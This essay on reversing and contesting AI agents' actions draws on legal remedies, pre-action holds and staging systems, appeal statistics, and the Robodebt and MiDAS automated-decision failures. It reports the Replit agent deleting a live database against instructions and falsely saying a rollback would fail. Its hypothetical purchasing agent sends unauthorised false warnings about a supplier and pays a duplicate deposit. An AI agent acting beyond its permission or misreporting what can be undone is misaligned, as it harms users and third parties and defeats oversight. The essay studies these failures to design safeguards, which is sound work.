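In July 2025 an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it not to make further changes without permission. By his account, the database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent admitted the deletion and told him that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered his data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones.

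Most of what is known about the incident comes from Lemkin's posts and Replit's response. On that evidence, the agent was wrong about its own tools, and its error could have made a recoverable loss permanent. A less persistent customer might have started rebuilding the database from scratch, and the new entries would have complicated any later restoration.

A reviewer should test any claim that an action can't be reversed, whether the agent or its principal makes it. The principal has a motive to believe the claim, since apologizing is usually easier than restoring what was lost. The reviewer could ask for the list of backups, the payment service's terms and the result of trying the reversal on a copy of the data.

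Claims that an action can be reversed need to be tested. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab containing unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text in a plain box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from the richer kind of editor that many websites use. The browsers were controlled by different methods, so the difference may not be due to Safari itself. Even so, reopening a tab may restore the text on one employee's computer but not on another's.

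### Legal remedies and their technical counterparts

The two sets of remedies match fairly well until a remedy needs the cooperation of someone outside the principal's control.

| Legal remedy | Technical counterpart | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aside | Restoring the earlier state from a backup or version history | A court can change what the decision meant legally in the past; a restored file only changes the current record |
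| Sending back for a new decision | Running the task again with corrected information | A new run may repeat the mistake if the configuration caused it |
| Sending back while leaving in force | Keeping the change, marking it as disputed, and running the task again | Software can make the old decision expire on a fixed date |
| Restitution | A compensating action such as a refund | A court can compel repayment; an agent can only ask for it |
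| Protection for those who relied on the decision | Restoring only what nobody has changed since | Software detects overlapping changes but not good faith |
| Damages | None | Someone has to value the loss and pay for it |

A restored record also shouldn't hide what happened. When a court sets a decision aside, it still describes the decision in its judgment and explains what was wrong with it. The hospital should likewise keep the action record of the suspension and mark it as set aside. If it deletes the action record, it loses the evidence it needs to find other suppliers that the agent has mixed up.

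### What the glove supplier gets back

**The suspension (A)** is the easiest to reverse. For the first few hours it may have been restorable in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, since the hospital had the old status on record, could write it back, and had not yet told anyone. Six weeks later it no longer is, because the hospital has told others. The hospital should set the suspension aside from the beginning, correct the register and the agent's memory, and tell the supplier that it has done so.

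That leaves the orders the supplier didn't receive. If its contract promised a minimum quantity, the hospital owes it the lost profit. Without such a promise, the hospital was free to buy elsewhere, and the supplier probably has no legal claim. Under a fair internal rule, the hospital might still offer the supplier the next order, unless that would break a contract with someone else.

**The deposit (B)** is mainly the hospital's problem. The agent was allowed to pay deposits, so the hospital probably has a binding contract with the replacement firm. A buyer usually can't escape a contract just because it was wrong about needing the goods. The reviewer has no power over the replacement firm, which isn't part of the complaint. The hospital can cancel if the terms allow it, but would lose whatever part of the deposit they let the firm keep. Keeping the order as a second source of gloves might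 be cheaper.

Suppose the deposit was £20,000, and the hospital then reset the agent, which paid the same amount again. No contract covers the second payment, so the hospital can claim it back through restitution. If the firm honestly believed the extra money was for a larger order and spent £3,000 on packaging it can't otherwise use, it could argue that it should return only £17,000. The glove supplier has no claim to any of this money, because the payments came from the hospital and took nothing from the supplier.

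**The emails (C)** are irreversible. Some email systems can recall a message, but that wouldn't help with buyers who have already read it. The remaining remedies are to correct the claim and pay for the damage it did.

Research on memory suggests that a correction works better when it offers another explanation. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read reports that blamed a warehouse fire on flammable materials in a closet, followed by a report that the closet had been empty. Many readers still used the flammable materials to explain the fire, though they did so less if the correction also gave them another cause. An email that just withdraws the earlier warning may therefore leave buyers vaguely suspicious of the supplier's gloves. The hospital should explain that a different company with a similar name failed the check, and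 give both registration numbers.

A named person at the hospital should send the correction to every address that received the first email, with a subject line that makes its purpose obvious. The email should ask each receiving hospital whether it passed the warning on and whether it suspended the supplier as a result. Some hospitals may have their own AI purchasing agents, which could have saved the warning as a fact about the supplier. Telling a human buyer about the error won't change what the software has stored, so the email should also ask each hospital to correct any saved copy.

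Payment is the last resort. The offer of amends, a procedure in English law under the Defamation Act 1996, would suit the hospital. It lets a publisher that has made a mistake offer to publish a suitable correction and apology and to pay compensation, which a judge sets if the two sides can't agree. The supplier's loss would be easiest to prove at hospitals that confirm they stopped ordering because of the email, and hard to prove at those that never reply or were thinking of changing supplier anyway.

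A fixed minimum payment would help with these cases. EU rules already give air passengers a set sum for many long delays, so they don't have to prove what their lost time was worth. A principal could promise a set amount to each recipient of a false and damaging statement by its agent, and pay more if the affected party can show a larger loss. It would have to limit this to statements about identifiable people or firms, or the cost of minor errors could become unreasonable. For the glove supplier, forty such payments might cover the time it spends phoning hospitals to explain that it is a different company.

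## What should happen before an action that cannot be undone?

Even if the hospital corrects the forty emails, the glove supplier may still lose customers. A chance to object before the emails went out would help it far more. Courts face the same problem when a decision does most of its damage while the case is pending. They sometimes require a hearing before a decision takes effect, and sometimes suspend a decision until they have reviewed it.

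### Hearings before a benefit stops

The leading American case on hearings before the government acts is the Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents on welfare challenged the way the city stopped their payments. A caseworker who doubted that someone still qualified had to discuss the doubts with the recipient and then persuade a supervisor that the person no longer qualified. The supervisor sent the recipient a letter that gave the reasons and allowed seven days to ask a higher official for a review. The recipient could send that official a written statement but couldn't appear in person or question witnesses. If the official agreed with the supervisor, payments stopped at once. The recipient could have a full hearing afterwards, and anyone who won received all the money the city had wrongly withheld.

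In principle, the city could completely reverse a mistake. The Court still required a hearing before payments stopped, because stopping them might deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone who is looking for food and rent money also has less time to fight the welfare office. The hearing could be less formal than a trial, but the recipient needed to know the reasons, speak in person, question opposing witnesses, and get a reasoned decision from an impartial official who had taken no part in the original one.

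The Court treated welfare as a special case and said that a blacklisted government contractor doesn't face the same danger. The glove supplier is much like that contractor. It can probably survive a few weeks without the hospital's orders, so *Goldberg* is weak support for a hearing before the suspension.

Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) refused to extend the requirement to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received these since 1968. In 1972 a state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him it thought he had recovered, and invited him to send more evidence. He wrote back to disagree, the agency confirmed its view, and his payments ended. The Court weighed three factors:

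- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much another safeguard would probably help
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the safeguard

Eldridge's interest counted for less than a welfare recipient's because disability benefits don't depend on financial need, and he could apply for other help if he became poor. An oral hearing would also add less, since these decisions mostly rest on medical reports that a claimant can answer in writing. And Eldridge would receive full back pay if he eventually won.

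Back pay that arrives late may not repair all the harm caused by losing a benefit. The Court acknowledged that a claimant waited more than a year between losing the benefit and getting a decision after a hearing. Justice Brennan's dissent mentioned indications that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession after the payments stopped. Back pay would not have recovered the house. The restorable share, the fraction of the harm that a successful challenge could still repair, therefore depends on how long the challenge takes and what the person can endure in the meantime.

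For the purchasing agent, the *Mathews* factors favour a short written exchange in which the supplier sees the accusation and has a day or two to reply. The supplier doesn't need to appear in person, because a registration number is even easier to document than a medical condition.

### Suspending a decision during review

A stay is a court order that suspends a decision while the court considers whether it was lawful. The standard American test for granting one comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, a citizen of Cameroon who said he had been persecuted for joining protests there, asked an appeals court to delay his deportation until it had decided his case. Courts once could not review a deportation order after the person had left the country, so filing a case usually suspended the deportation automatically. In 1996, Congress allowed cases to continue after departure and ended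 the automatic stay.

The Supreme Court held that judges deciding whether to grant a stay should consider whether the applicant has made a strong showing of likely success, whether the applicant will suffer irreparable injury without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two factors matter most. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, still gives this as the standard test, but adds that the Supreme Court now rarely explains how it decides emergency requests.

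The Court also held that deportation is not irreparable in itself, because the government could help people who won their cases to return and could restore their immigration status. The government had assured the Court that this was its policy and practice. Three years later, after another court had ordered it to disclose emails from the preparation of its brief, the government corrected that assurance in the Office of the Solicitor General's *SG Letter nken v holder* (2012). *Regrets, but no apology* (Denniston, 2012) reports that the letter also set out changes that would let people who won their cases return in good time.

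The Court had relied on the party that wanted to act for its estimate of what could be undone. A hospital that says "we can always send a correction" is making the same kind of estimate, and someone else should check it before the emails go out.

### Notice, holds and smaller steps

An AI agent's principal can give outsiders similar protection by combining advance notice with a hold, a delay during which someone can challenge or cancel an action before it takes effect. A hold on an outward action requires staging, in which the agent prepares the action completely but software keeps it from reaching anyone until a person or a rule releases it.

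The purchasing agent could draft its forty emails, hold them, and message the glove supplier first. The message would say that the hospital plans to report the supplier's failed safety check to forty other hospitals at noon on Thursday, and would give the registration number on the notice. The supplier would reply with its own, different number, and the hospital would delete the drafts. Lawfare recommends designing the means of challenge into a government AI system from the start. That applies here too, because a hold is of little use if the agent's email tool sends everything immediately.

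Sometimes the agent can take a smaller step instead of waiting. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) describe "delegation envelopes", sets of actions that an organisation authorises in advance. In their example, an agent that rebooks business trips may place a temporary hold on a fare, but must get approval before buying an international ticket or one that costs over $200 more than the original. They also suggest letting an agent draft a message without sending it, or isolate a computer without deleting its data. Their framework is conceptual, and they report no tests of it. Similarly, the purchasing agent could ask the replacement firm to reserve some gloves before paying a deposit, and pause new orders from the glove supplier without recording a failed check.

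Checks before an action are still necessary when backups exist. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving a copy of whatever an agent is about to change or delete, but still recommends human approval before irreversible actions that affect external systems.

### How Cordon stages an agent's effects

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that stages a whole task. In their main example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message about the problem for a team chat channel. Reading logs and notifying the team are both routine, but together they can expose the key. Checking each tool call separately could easily miss this.

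Cordon intercepts tool calls before they take effect. It applies file changes to a separate version that the agent can read but nothing outside the task can see, and it holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. It also records which earlier results each change or message used. At the end of the task, it checks everything together against the user's current intent, the authority the user has granted, and the system's policy. If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes permanent and releases the messages. Otherwise, it discards both.

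The main test used 45 workflows, which combined nine categories of existing defence with five kinds of risk, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. An agent with no protection completed the harmful action in all 45. Defences that Chen and colleagues adapted from existing approaches prevented the action in 14 workflows, detected it only afterwards in 5, and missed it in 26. Cordon prevented it in all 45.

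The perfect score deserves some caution because the researchers wrote the workflows, used a single model, and drew their definition of a violation from the same rules that Cordon enforces. It is good evidence that staging works against the failures it was designed for, but much weaker evidence that it works against mistakes nobody anticipated. Cordon didn't noticeably impair ordinary work. On samples from two standard benchmarks, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it on one, and 100% either way on the other.

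Staging was also fairly quick. The average task took 25.55 seconds without Cordon and 31.35 seconds, or 22.7% longer, when the system requested and received approval for every risky action. The average fell to 23.64 seconds when the system rejected risky actions instead, because many tasks ended early. But the published times imply that each approval took only about 12 seconds. That may be long enough for someone already at a screen, but a glove supplier would need hours or days.

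Cordon can only stage actions that pass through it, so an unsupported plug-in could still send an email directly. Its checks also reflect only the principal's side. The hospital never authorised warnings to other hospitals, so Cordon might well have stopped the emails. But if the hospital had authorised warnings about suppliers that fail safety checks, Cordon could have traced the emails to a genuine notice and released them, because it has no way to detect that the notice is about another firm. It does provide an outbox where the emails could wait while the supplier answers.

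### Who gets asked

Developers already make some agents stop for permission. Chen and colleagues list OpenAI's Codex CLI and Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Code among the tools that use lists of allowed actions, permission prompts or human approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which software first blocks forbidden actions, then approves low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, taking account of whether each action is reversible and how much damage it could do. According to the paper, Claude Code has five permission settings, ranging from a prompt before any dangerous action to no prompts.

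These are outside researchers' descriptions from the first half of 2026, and the products may have changed since. In both accounts, permission comes from the user or someone else on the principal's side, and neither mentions asking the person the action will affect. Waghmare and Sufi's classification also centers on the principal, since it judges whether an action is recoverable by what the acting principal can restore or compensate. Shi and DiFranzo observe that the party who grants permission and the party who needs a remedy are often different people. They give the example of an airline agent that cancels another passenger's ticket at a customer's request.

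Asking the principal helps when the agent has misunderstood its instructions. A hospital manager who saw forty warnings in the outbox might say that nobody had asked for them. But the manager would be looking at the same notice the agent saw and could easily miss the mistaken identity, which the supplier would spot immediately. An agent should therefore ask its principal whether it has authority for an action, and ask the affected party whether its facts about that party are right.

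### An illustrative rule for when to wait

Holding every action would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. The following rule is an illustration of how a principal could choose, and all the numbers in it are invented. Hold an action if

p × H × (1 − s) × c > D

where p is the probability that the action is a mistake, H is the harm if it is, s is the restorable share, c is the chance that a challenge during the hold would catch the mistake, and D is the cost of the delay.

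The left-hand side is the expected harm that the hold prevents and a later challenge could not repair. The terms roughly follow the *Mathews* factors: H is the private interest, p the risk of error, c the value of the extra safeguard, and D the burden of providing it. The restorable share corresponds to Eldridge's back pay.

| | A: suspension | C: emails |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a mistake (p) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
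| Harm if mistaken (H) | £5,000 | £200,000 |
| Share no later challenge can restore (1 − s) | 0.05 | 1 |
| Chance a challenge catches it (c) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected harm prevented | £3 | £2,400 |
| Cost of delay (D) | £150 | £150 |
| Result | Act now and notify | Hold |

The agent should hold the emails and go ahead with the suspension. This conclusion doesn't depend on precise estimates. A restorable share of zero is pessimistic for the emails, because a good correction would repair some of the damage. If it repaired half, holding the emails would still prevent £1,200 of expected harm. With the original figures, the hospital should hold the emails unless fewer than about one in 800 such warnings are mistaken.

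The rule also helps to set the length of a hold. Suppose the £150 covers a two-day hold, at £75 a day. Holding for a full week might raise the chance of catching a mistake from 0.6 to 0.65, which would prevent another £200 of expected harm. The two-day hold is still better, because the five extra days would cost £375.

Any assessment of the harm should include the action's later effects. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible step in a long task can limit every later correction, so its harm includes everything it sets in motion. In this case, that would include the effects on a hospital that drops the supplier because of the email, and on others that hear the claim from that hospital.

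Related actions also need to be scored together. If the hospital used a fixed threshold of £150 and assessed each email separately, each would carry £5,000 of harm and score only £60, so the software would release all forty. Armesto and Kolb point out more generally that an organisation may prohibit a sequence of actions even though it permits each one individually. Cordon checks a whole task at once, which would help to enforce such a limit.

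The rule determines only whether to wait for a challenge, not whether the action is a good idea. Even if the suspension were certain to be a mistake, the left-hand side would reach only £150, which doesn't exceed the cost of delay. An agent that has good reason to think it has the wrong firm should not suspend it.

Most of the harm in the calculation falls on the supplier, so the hospital should have to count outsiders' losses as well as its own. Someone outside the team that wants to act should set the values for harm and restorable share for each type of action.

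### When waiting does the damage

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. If the notice had named the right firm and its gloves really did expose staff to infection, a two-day hold could have caused injuries at forty hospitals that no later ruling could undo.

The rule still works in this case, because the cost of delay would no longer be £150. If waiting two days would cause £10,000 of expected injuries, after allowing for the chance that the warning is false, the hospital should send the emails immediately. Courts accept the same reasoning. *Goldberg* cites earlier cases that let officials act first and hold a hearing later when the public was in danger, such as when they seized rotten food or mislabelled vitamins.

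An emergency justifies only the actions it requires. The hospital could remove the gloves from its own wards at once, since it can put them back. In its warning to the other hospitals, it could give the registration number from the notice, say that nobody has yet confirmed which firm the number belongs to, and promise an update by a stated time. It should send the supplier the same message at the same time, with the phone number of someone who can act on the supplier's reply.

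The review afterwards has to be prompt, and setting a deadline isn't enough to ensure that. New York's rules in *Goldberg* required a hearing within ten working days of a request and a decision within another twelve, but the state's side admitted in court that officials didn't meet these limits. Software can make a deadline harder to ignore. For example, the agent could prepare a withdrawal when it issues the warning, and send it after 48 hours unless a named person has confirmed the facts. The hospital should also review a sample of the actions its agent treated as emergencies, or the agent could gradually come to treat most actions that way.

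### When people approve without looking

If an agent constantly asks for permission, the person answering may stop reading the requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls this approval fatigue, and Shi and DiFranzo warn that it leads to superficial consent. Neither source measured how quickly the fatigue sets in, but the concern is plausible because the approval software Waghmare and Sufi tested would have interrupted each ordinary run more than 1.5 times on average.

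Under the rule, a hold is not worthwhile if the approver is careless. If the hospital's approver catches only 3% of mistaken warnings, the expected harm prevented falls from £2,400 to £120, which is less than the cost of the delay.

Fewer and clearer questions would help. The rule lets the suspension and similar actions go ahead without a prompt, so the approver has more attention for the emails. Shi and DiFranzo recommend showing the exact effect of an action just before it happens, because "shall I proceed?" doesn't give the approver enough information. For the emails, the prompt should show the supplier's registration number next to the one on the notice and list the forty recipients. Cordon's rules also limit each approval to one action, one destination and one period, so approving a warning today wouldn't authorise another next month.

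The affected party is much less likely to suffer from approval fatigue. A hospital manager might see thirty prompts in a day, but the glove supplier will rarely be told that it is about to be reported as unsafe, so it has every reason to read that message carefully. Some notices will still go to an old address or a spam folder, so silence shouldn't count as agreement when the possible harm is severe. If the supplier doesn't reply in such a case, someone at the hospital should phone it or check the facts independently before releasing the emails.

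### When objectors want the delay

Advance notice also helps firms that deserve the warning. A supplier that had failed a safety check could deny it, gain another week, and sell its remaining stock to hospitals that hadn't heard about the failure. If every objection extended a hold, dishonest firms would always object.

Under *Nken*, a stay is not a matter of right, and a mere possibility of winning is not enough to get one. The Court added that the public interest in a prompt deportation may be greater if the person has prolonged their time in the country by abusing the legal process. A hold on an agent's action could work similarly. The first two days would be automatic, and a reviewer would extend the hold only if the objection is probably correct and the action would cause irreparable harm. A registration certificate with a different number would justify an extension, but a denial without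 evidence would not. The hospital could withdraw the automatic hold from a firm that repeatedly makes false objections.

These limits would also make it harder for a rival to block the hospital's purchases. The rule wouldn't hold most orders, because they are cheap to cancel, and only the firms directly concerned could ask to extend a hold on the rest.

Sometimes giving notice would defeat the purpose of the action. A supplier that learns the hospital is about to report it for fraud might destroy its invoices. English courts can freeze a defendant's assets without warning for a similar reason, and hear the defendant's side soon afterwards. The hospital could keep such a report in the outbox while someone outside the purchasing team looks for the errors the supplier would have pointed out. The supplier would get a chance to answer as soon as the evidence was safe.

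## How often do appeals correct wrong decisions?

A right of appeal corrects the glove supplier's mistaken suspension only if the supplier notices it, files a complaint, wins, and then gets its place on the register back. Official statistics mostly cover filing and winning, because an agency can count the appeals it receives but not the people who never realised something had gone wrong. Figures from three large systems still show how many people drop out along the way.

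### Disability benefits

The US Social Security Administration runs Disability Insurance, the programme that stopped George Eldridge's payments. An applicant who is refused can ask a different official to reconsider, and then request a hearing before an administrative law judge. The next steps are an appeals council and then the federal courts.

The Social Security Administration's *Annual Statistical Report on the Social Security Disability Insurance Program, 2024* groups applications by filing year. The table shows medical decisions on applications filed in 2020, nearly all of which had a final outcome by mid-2024.

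| Stage | Decisions | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial decision | 1,297,180 | 465,745 | 35.9% |
| Reconsideration | 423,344 | 54,491 | 12.9% |
| Hearing or above | 277,549 | 147,342 | 53.1% |

The initial decision went against 831,435 applicants. About half of them got a reconsideration, and only one in eight of those succeeded. Roughly three quarters of the people who lost again went on to a hearing, where more than half won. Appeals reversed 24% of the initial refusals. Almost three quarters of the successful appellants won at a hearing or later, a stage that people who gave up after the reconsideration never reached.

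The table leaves out 716,672 applications from 2020 that the agency turned down on non-medical grounds, most often because the applicant hadn't worked enough in recent years.

The share of more recent applicants whose claims are granted will fall as the slower cases finish. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Annual Report of the SSI Program* (2026), which covers a related benefit for people with little income, explains that the agency generally grants claims faster than it refuses them. The same report warns that applying and appealing can take several years. According to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says* (2026), the agency had reduced the average processing time for hearings to 265 days by March 2026, the shortest in two decades, but this doesn't include the wait for the two earlier decisions.

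### Medical treatment

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that older Americans can choose instead of traditional Medicare. Nearly all of their members need the insurer's approval before some expensive treatments, such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses the figures that insurers have to give the government. (KFF is a health policy research organisation.)

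Insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and refused 4.1 million of them, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Only 11.5% of the refusals were appealed, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed about 9% of all refusals, while about 3.6 million went unchallenged.

Appeal and reversal rates vary a lot between insurers. Members of Kaiser plans appealed 1.6% of refusals and won 51.0% of those appeals. CVS members appealed 19.9% of refusals, the highest share, and Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed refusals. In traditional Medicare, which requires advance approval for far fewer services, people appealed 6.4% of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7% of those appeals.

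An insurer normally has 30 days to decide an appeal about treatment the patient hasn't yet had, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. KFF points out that patients who win may still have waited for care they needed, which can harm their health.

### Social media posts

Users of large online platforms in the EU can contest moderation decisions under the Digital Services Act, first with the platform itself and then with an independent out-of-court body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports figures that the European Commission published in February 2026. Over two years, users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Calculating how often users object would also require the total number of decisions the platforms made.

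Out-of-court bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved. Pingen's summary places these cases in the same two years, but Agence Europe dates them to the first half of 2025. If Agence Europe is right, very roughly one contested decision in 23,000 reached one of these bodies.

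Many people who take a complaint to an outside body choose the wrong one or bring a complaint it can't take. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the larger bodies, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, of which just over 3,300 fell within its scope. It now covers six platforms, and it accepted disputes about removed posts and suspended accounts only if the platform had acted within the previous six months, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

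An outside body also needs to see what it is judging. When someone disputes a suspended account, Appeals Centre Europe asks the platform for the last post from that account that the platform moderated. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, the centre reports that platforms are unable or unwilling to provide the post in the vast majority of cases. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, likewise conclude from 2025 data that platforms' limited participation and poor information sharing hold the system back. Some of these researchers work for User Rights, another dispute settlement body, so they have an interest in stronger rules, but their complaint is easy to believe. A hospital would hold back the glove supplier's appeal in the same way if it refused to show a reviewer the safety notice.

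The out-of-court bodies normally have 90 days to decide. Because their rulings aren't binding, a user can win and still not get the account back. In the 43 cases Pi and colleagues studied, success was also often partial or reversible, and they advise campaigners to treat implementing a victory as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. In one case, European regulators fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI, which did not comply and had no offices or assets in the EU for them to seize.

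### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The 80.7% figure for Medicare Advantage covers only the refusals that someone appealed. People don't appeal at random, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be different.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, and 100 of these refusals are wrong. Patients with a strong case are more likely to appeal, so 60 of the 100 wrongly refused patients appeal, but only 20 of the other 900 do. If the reviewer decides every appeal correctly, 60 of the 80 appeals succeed. The overturn rate is 75%, although only 10% of the refusals were wrong, and the 40 wrongly refused patients who didn't appeal never get the treatment they were entitled to.

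The real appeal figures barely narrow down the error rate. Even if every reversal in 2024 corrected a mistake and every refusal the insurers upheld was right, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unchallenged ones were right, to 98%, if they were all wrong, though neither extreme is plausible.

A reversal may not mean the first decision was wrong. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the right documents, in which case the insurer could have been correct to refuse it at the time. In a disability appeal, the judge may see new medical evidence, or the applicant's condition may have worsened since the first decision.

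The overturn rate also depends on who does the reviewing. Of the people who applied for disability benefits in 2005 and got a decision at a hearing or above, 73.6% won. For 2014 applicants, the figure was 49.4%. The share of applications granted at the initial stage hardly changed, going from 36.9% to 35.2%. The first-stage officials could have become more accurate without granting more claims, but a change in how judges decided seems at least as likely.

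People also fail to appeal for reasons unrelated to the strength of their case. *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals* (Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon, 2024) notes that minority homeowners in the US bear a disproportionate share of property tax yet are less likely to appeal. In a survey experiment with homeowners in Indiana, a lack of information and an expectation of discrimination both contributed to the gap. An agency that looked only at its appeals would therefore underestimate how much it overcharges minority homeowners.

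An auditor can find the error rate by checking a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody contested. Worledge and colleagues did something similar when they audited Los Angeles default judgments, in which the losing side had usually never appeared. A hospital could randomly pick fifty of its AI agent's actions each month and ask the people affected whether the facts were right.

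### Robodebt

In two government schemes, software made the same mistake thousands of times. Australia's scheme, which became known as Robodebt, began with a pilot in 2015 and ran with very little human involvement from 2016.

Australians on benefits reported their earnings every two weeks, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. Robodebt compared these reports with annual income from tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system divided the annual income evenly across 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. For example, a student might earn A$13,000 over the summer, stop working, and then claim benefits for the rest of the year. Averaging would treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which she had earned nothing. To disprove the debt, she might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

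The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts to be calculated from averaged income. Some people who appealed won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, set aside a debt because averaged income didn't prove that the person owed anything. He reached the same conclusion in other cases that year.

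These rulings helped the people who had appealed, but they didn't stop the scheme. The department kept using the same method and didn't appeal to the tribunal's higher level, which published its decisions. Because the lower level didn't publish its rulings, other people with the same kind of debt had no way to know that the tribunal had found such debts unlawful.

At first, going to court didn't settle the question either. After Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, and the government argued that there was nothing left to decide. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, also sued. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and about a week later it conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt had no legal basis. This was more than two and a half years after Carney's first ruling.

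In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund A$721 million. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. The court said the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs, for the time people had gone without their money. In September 2025, after lawyers reopened the case in light of the inquiry's findings, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

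### MiDAS

In October 2013 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The software compared what people had told the agency when they claimed unemployment benefits with what their employers had reported. If the two differed, it sent the person a questionnaire. If no answer arrived within ten days, or the answer seemed unsatisfactory, MiDAS could find the person guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

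The agency then demanded the benefits back, with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could take the money from wages and tax refunds. People had 30 days to appeal, but the agency often sent its messages to an online account that they had stopped checking once they found work. Many learned of the accusation only when the agency took their money, after the deadline had passed.

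Someone who objected in time could still lose money. In late 2014, the agency told Grant Bauserman, whose case later reached the Michigan Supreme Court, that he owed nearly $20,000. He wrote to protest, but the agency took his tax refunds the following year. It later accepted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money.

The agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone in August 2015, four months after a group of claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. To settle that case, it agreed in early 2017 to review all 62,784 fraud findings from the period.

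| How the agency had decided | Fraud findings | Share wrong on review |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

By this count, about 44,000 fraud findings, 70% of the total, were wrong. By August 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million. Bauserman and others also wanted compensation for the harm the accusations had caused, such as ruined credit and bankruptcy. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that they could sue for it, and the state settled for $20 million that October.

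Michigan is unusual because every decision was eventually reviewed, including those that nobody had appealed. Individual appeals could never have revealed the 70% error rate, because so many people had missed the deadline. Human involvement didn't guarantee accuracy either, since staff still got 44% of their cases wrong. They may have had the harder cases, so the table doesn't show how much they improved on the software.

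The two schemes failed at different steps. In Australia, most people knew about their debts, and some won their appeals, but the department didn't apply those rulings to anyone else. In Michigan, many people didn't find out in time to file an appeal.

### When AI makes appeals cheap

AI tools could help people file appeals, since a chatbot can explain a decision and draft a complaint in minutes. *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) tested this on property tax appeals in Dallas County, Texas. Homeowners there pay tax on their home's official valuation and can protest it if they think it is too high.

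The experiment gave 645 households access to a website with information about their home, instructions for filing an appeal and evidence to support it. For half of the households, chosen at random, the website also had an AI chatbot, and 78% of this group started a conversation with it. In the chatbot group, 50.5% of households appealed without hiring a human agent, compared with 41.4% in the group without the chatbot.

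Since both groups had the same evidence and instructions, the chatbot must have done more than supply missing facts. Based on the conversations and what people clicked on, Holz and colleagues think it helped people decide what the information meant for their own case and act on it. The glove supplier might need similar help even if the hospital sent it a perfect notice.

The effect may not be the same elsewhere. According to the trial's registration, *Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz, 2026), the researchers recruited households by postcard and ran the experiment in the first half of May 2026. People who respond to a postcard about appealing their tax are probably keener to appeal than most. Some of those who filed on their own might otherwise have hired an agent, in which case the total share of households appealing rose by less than nine percentage points. More filings also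 don't necessarily mean more successful appeals, because a chatbot that led people to file hopeless appeals would raise the number filed too.

The increase was smaller among less-advantaged households, which suggests the chatbot widened the existing gap. If this is typical, AI help would lead to more corrections, but most of them would go to people who were already more likely to get one.

Organisations can use AI to make decisions cheaply too. KFF reports that in January 2026 the US government began testing AI and similar technology in six states to decide whether traditional Medicare should approve certain treatments in advance. If refusing a request and contesting a refusal both cost almost nothing, there will be more of each, and the number of people available to review them will limit how quickly cases are resolved. Social Security still had 830,000 disability claims waiting in March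 2026, after reducing its backlog by about a third in 20 months.

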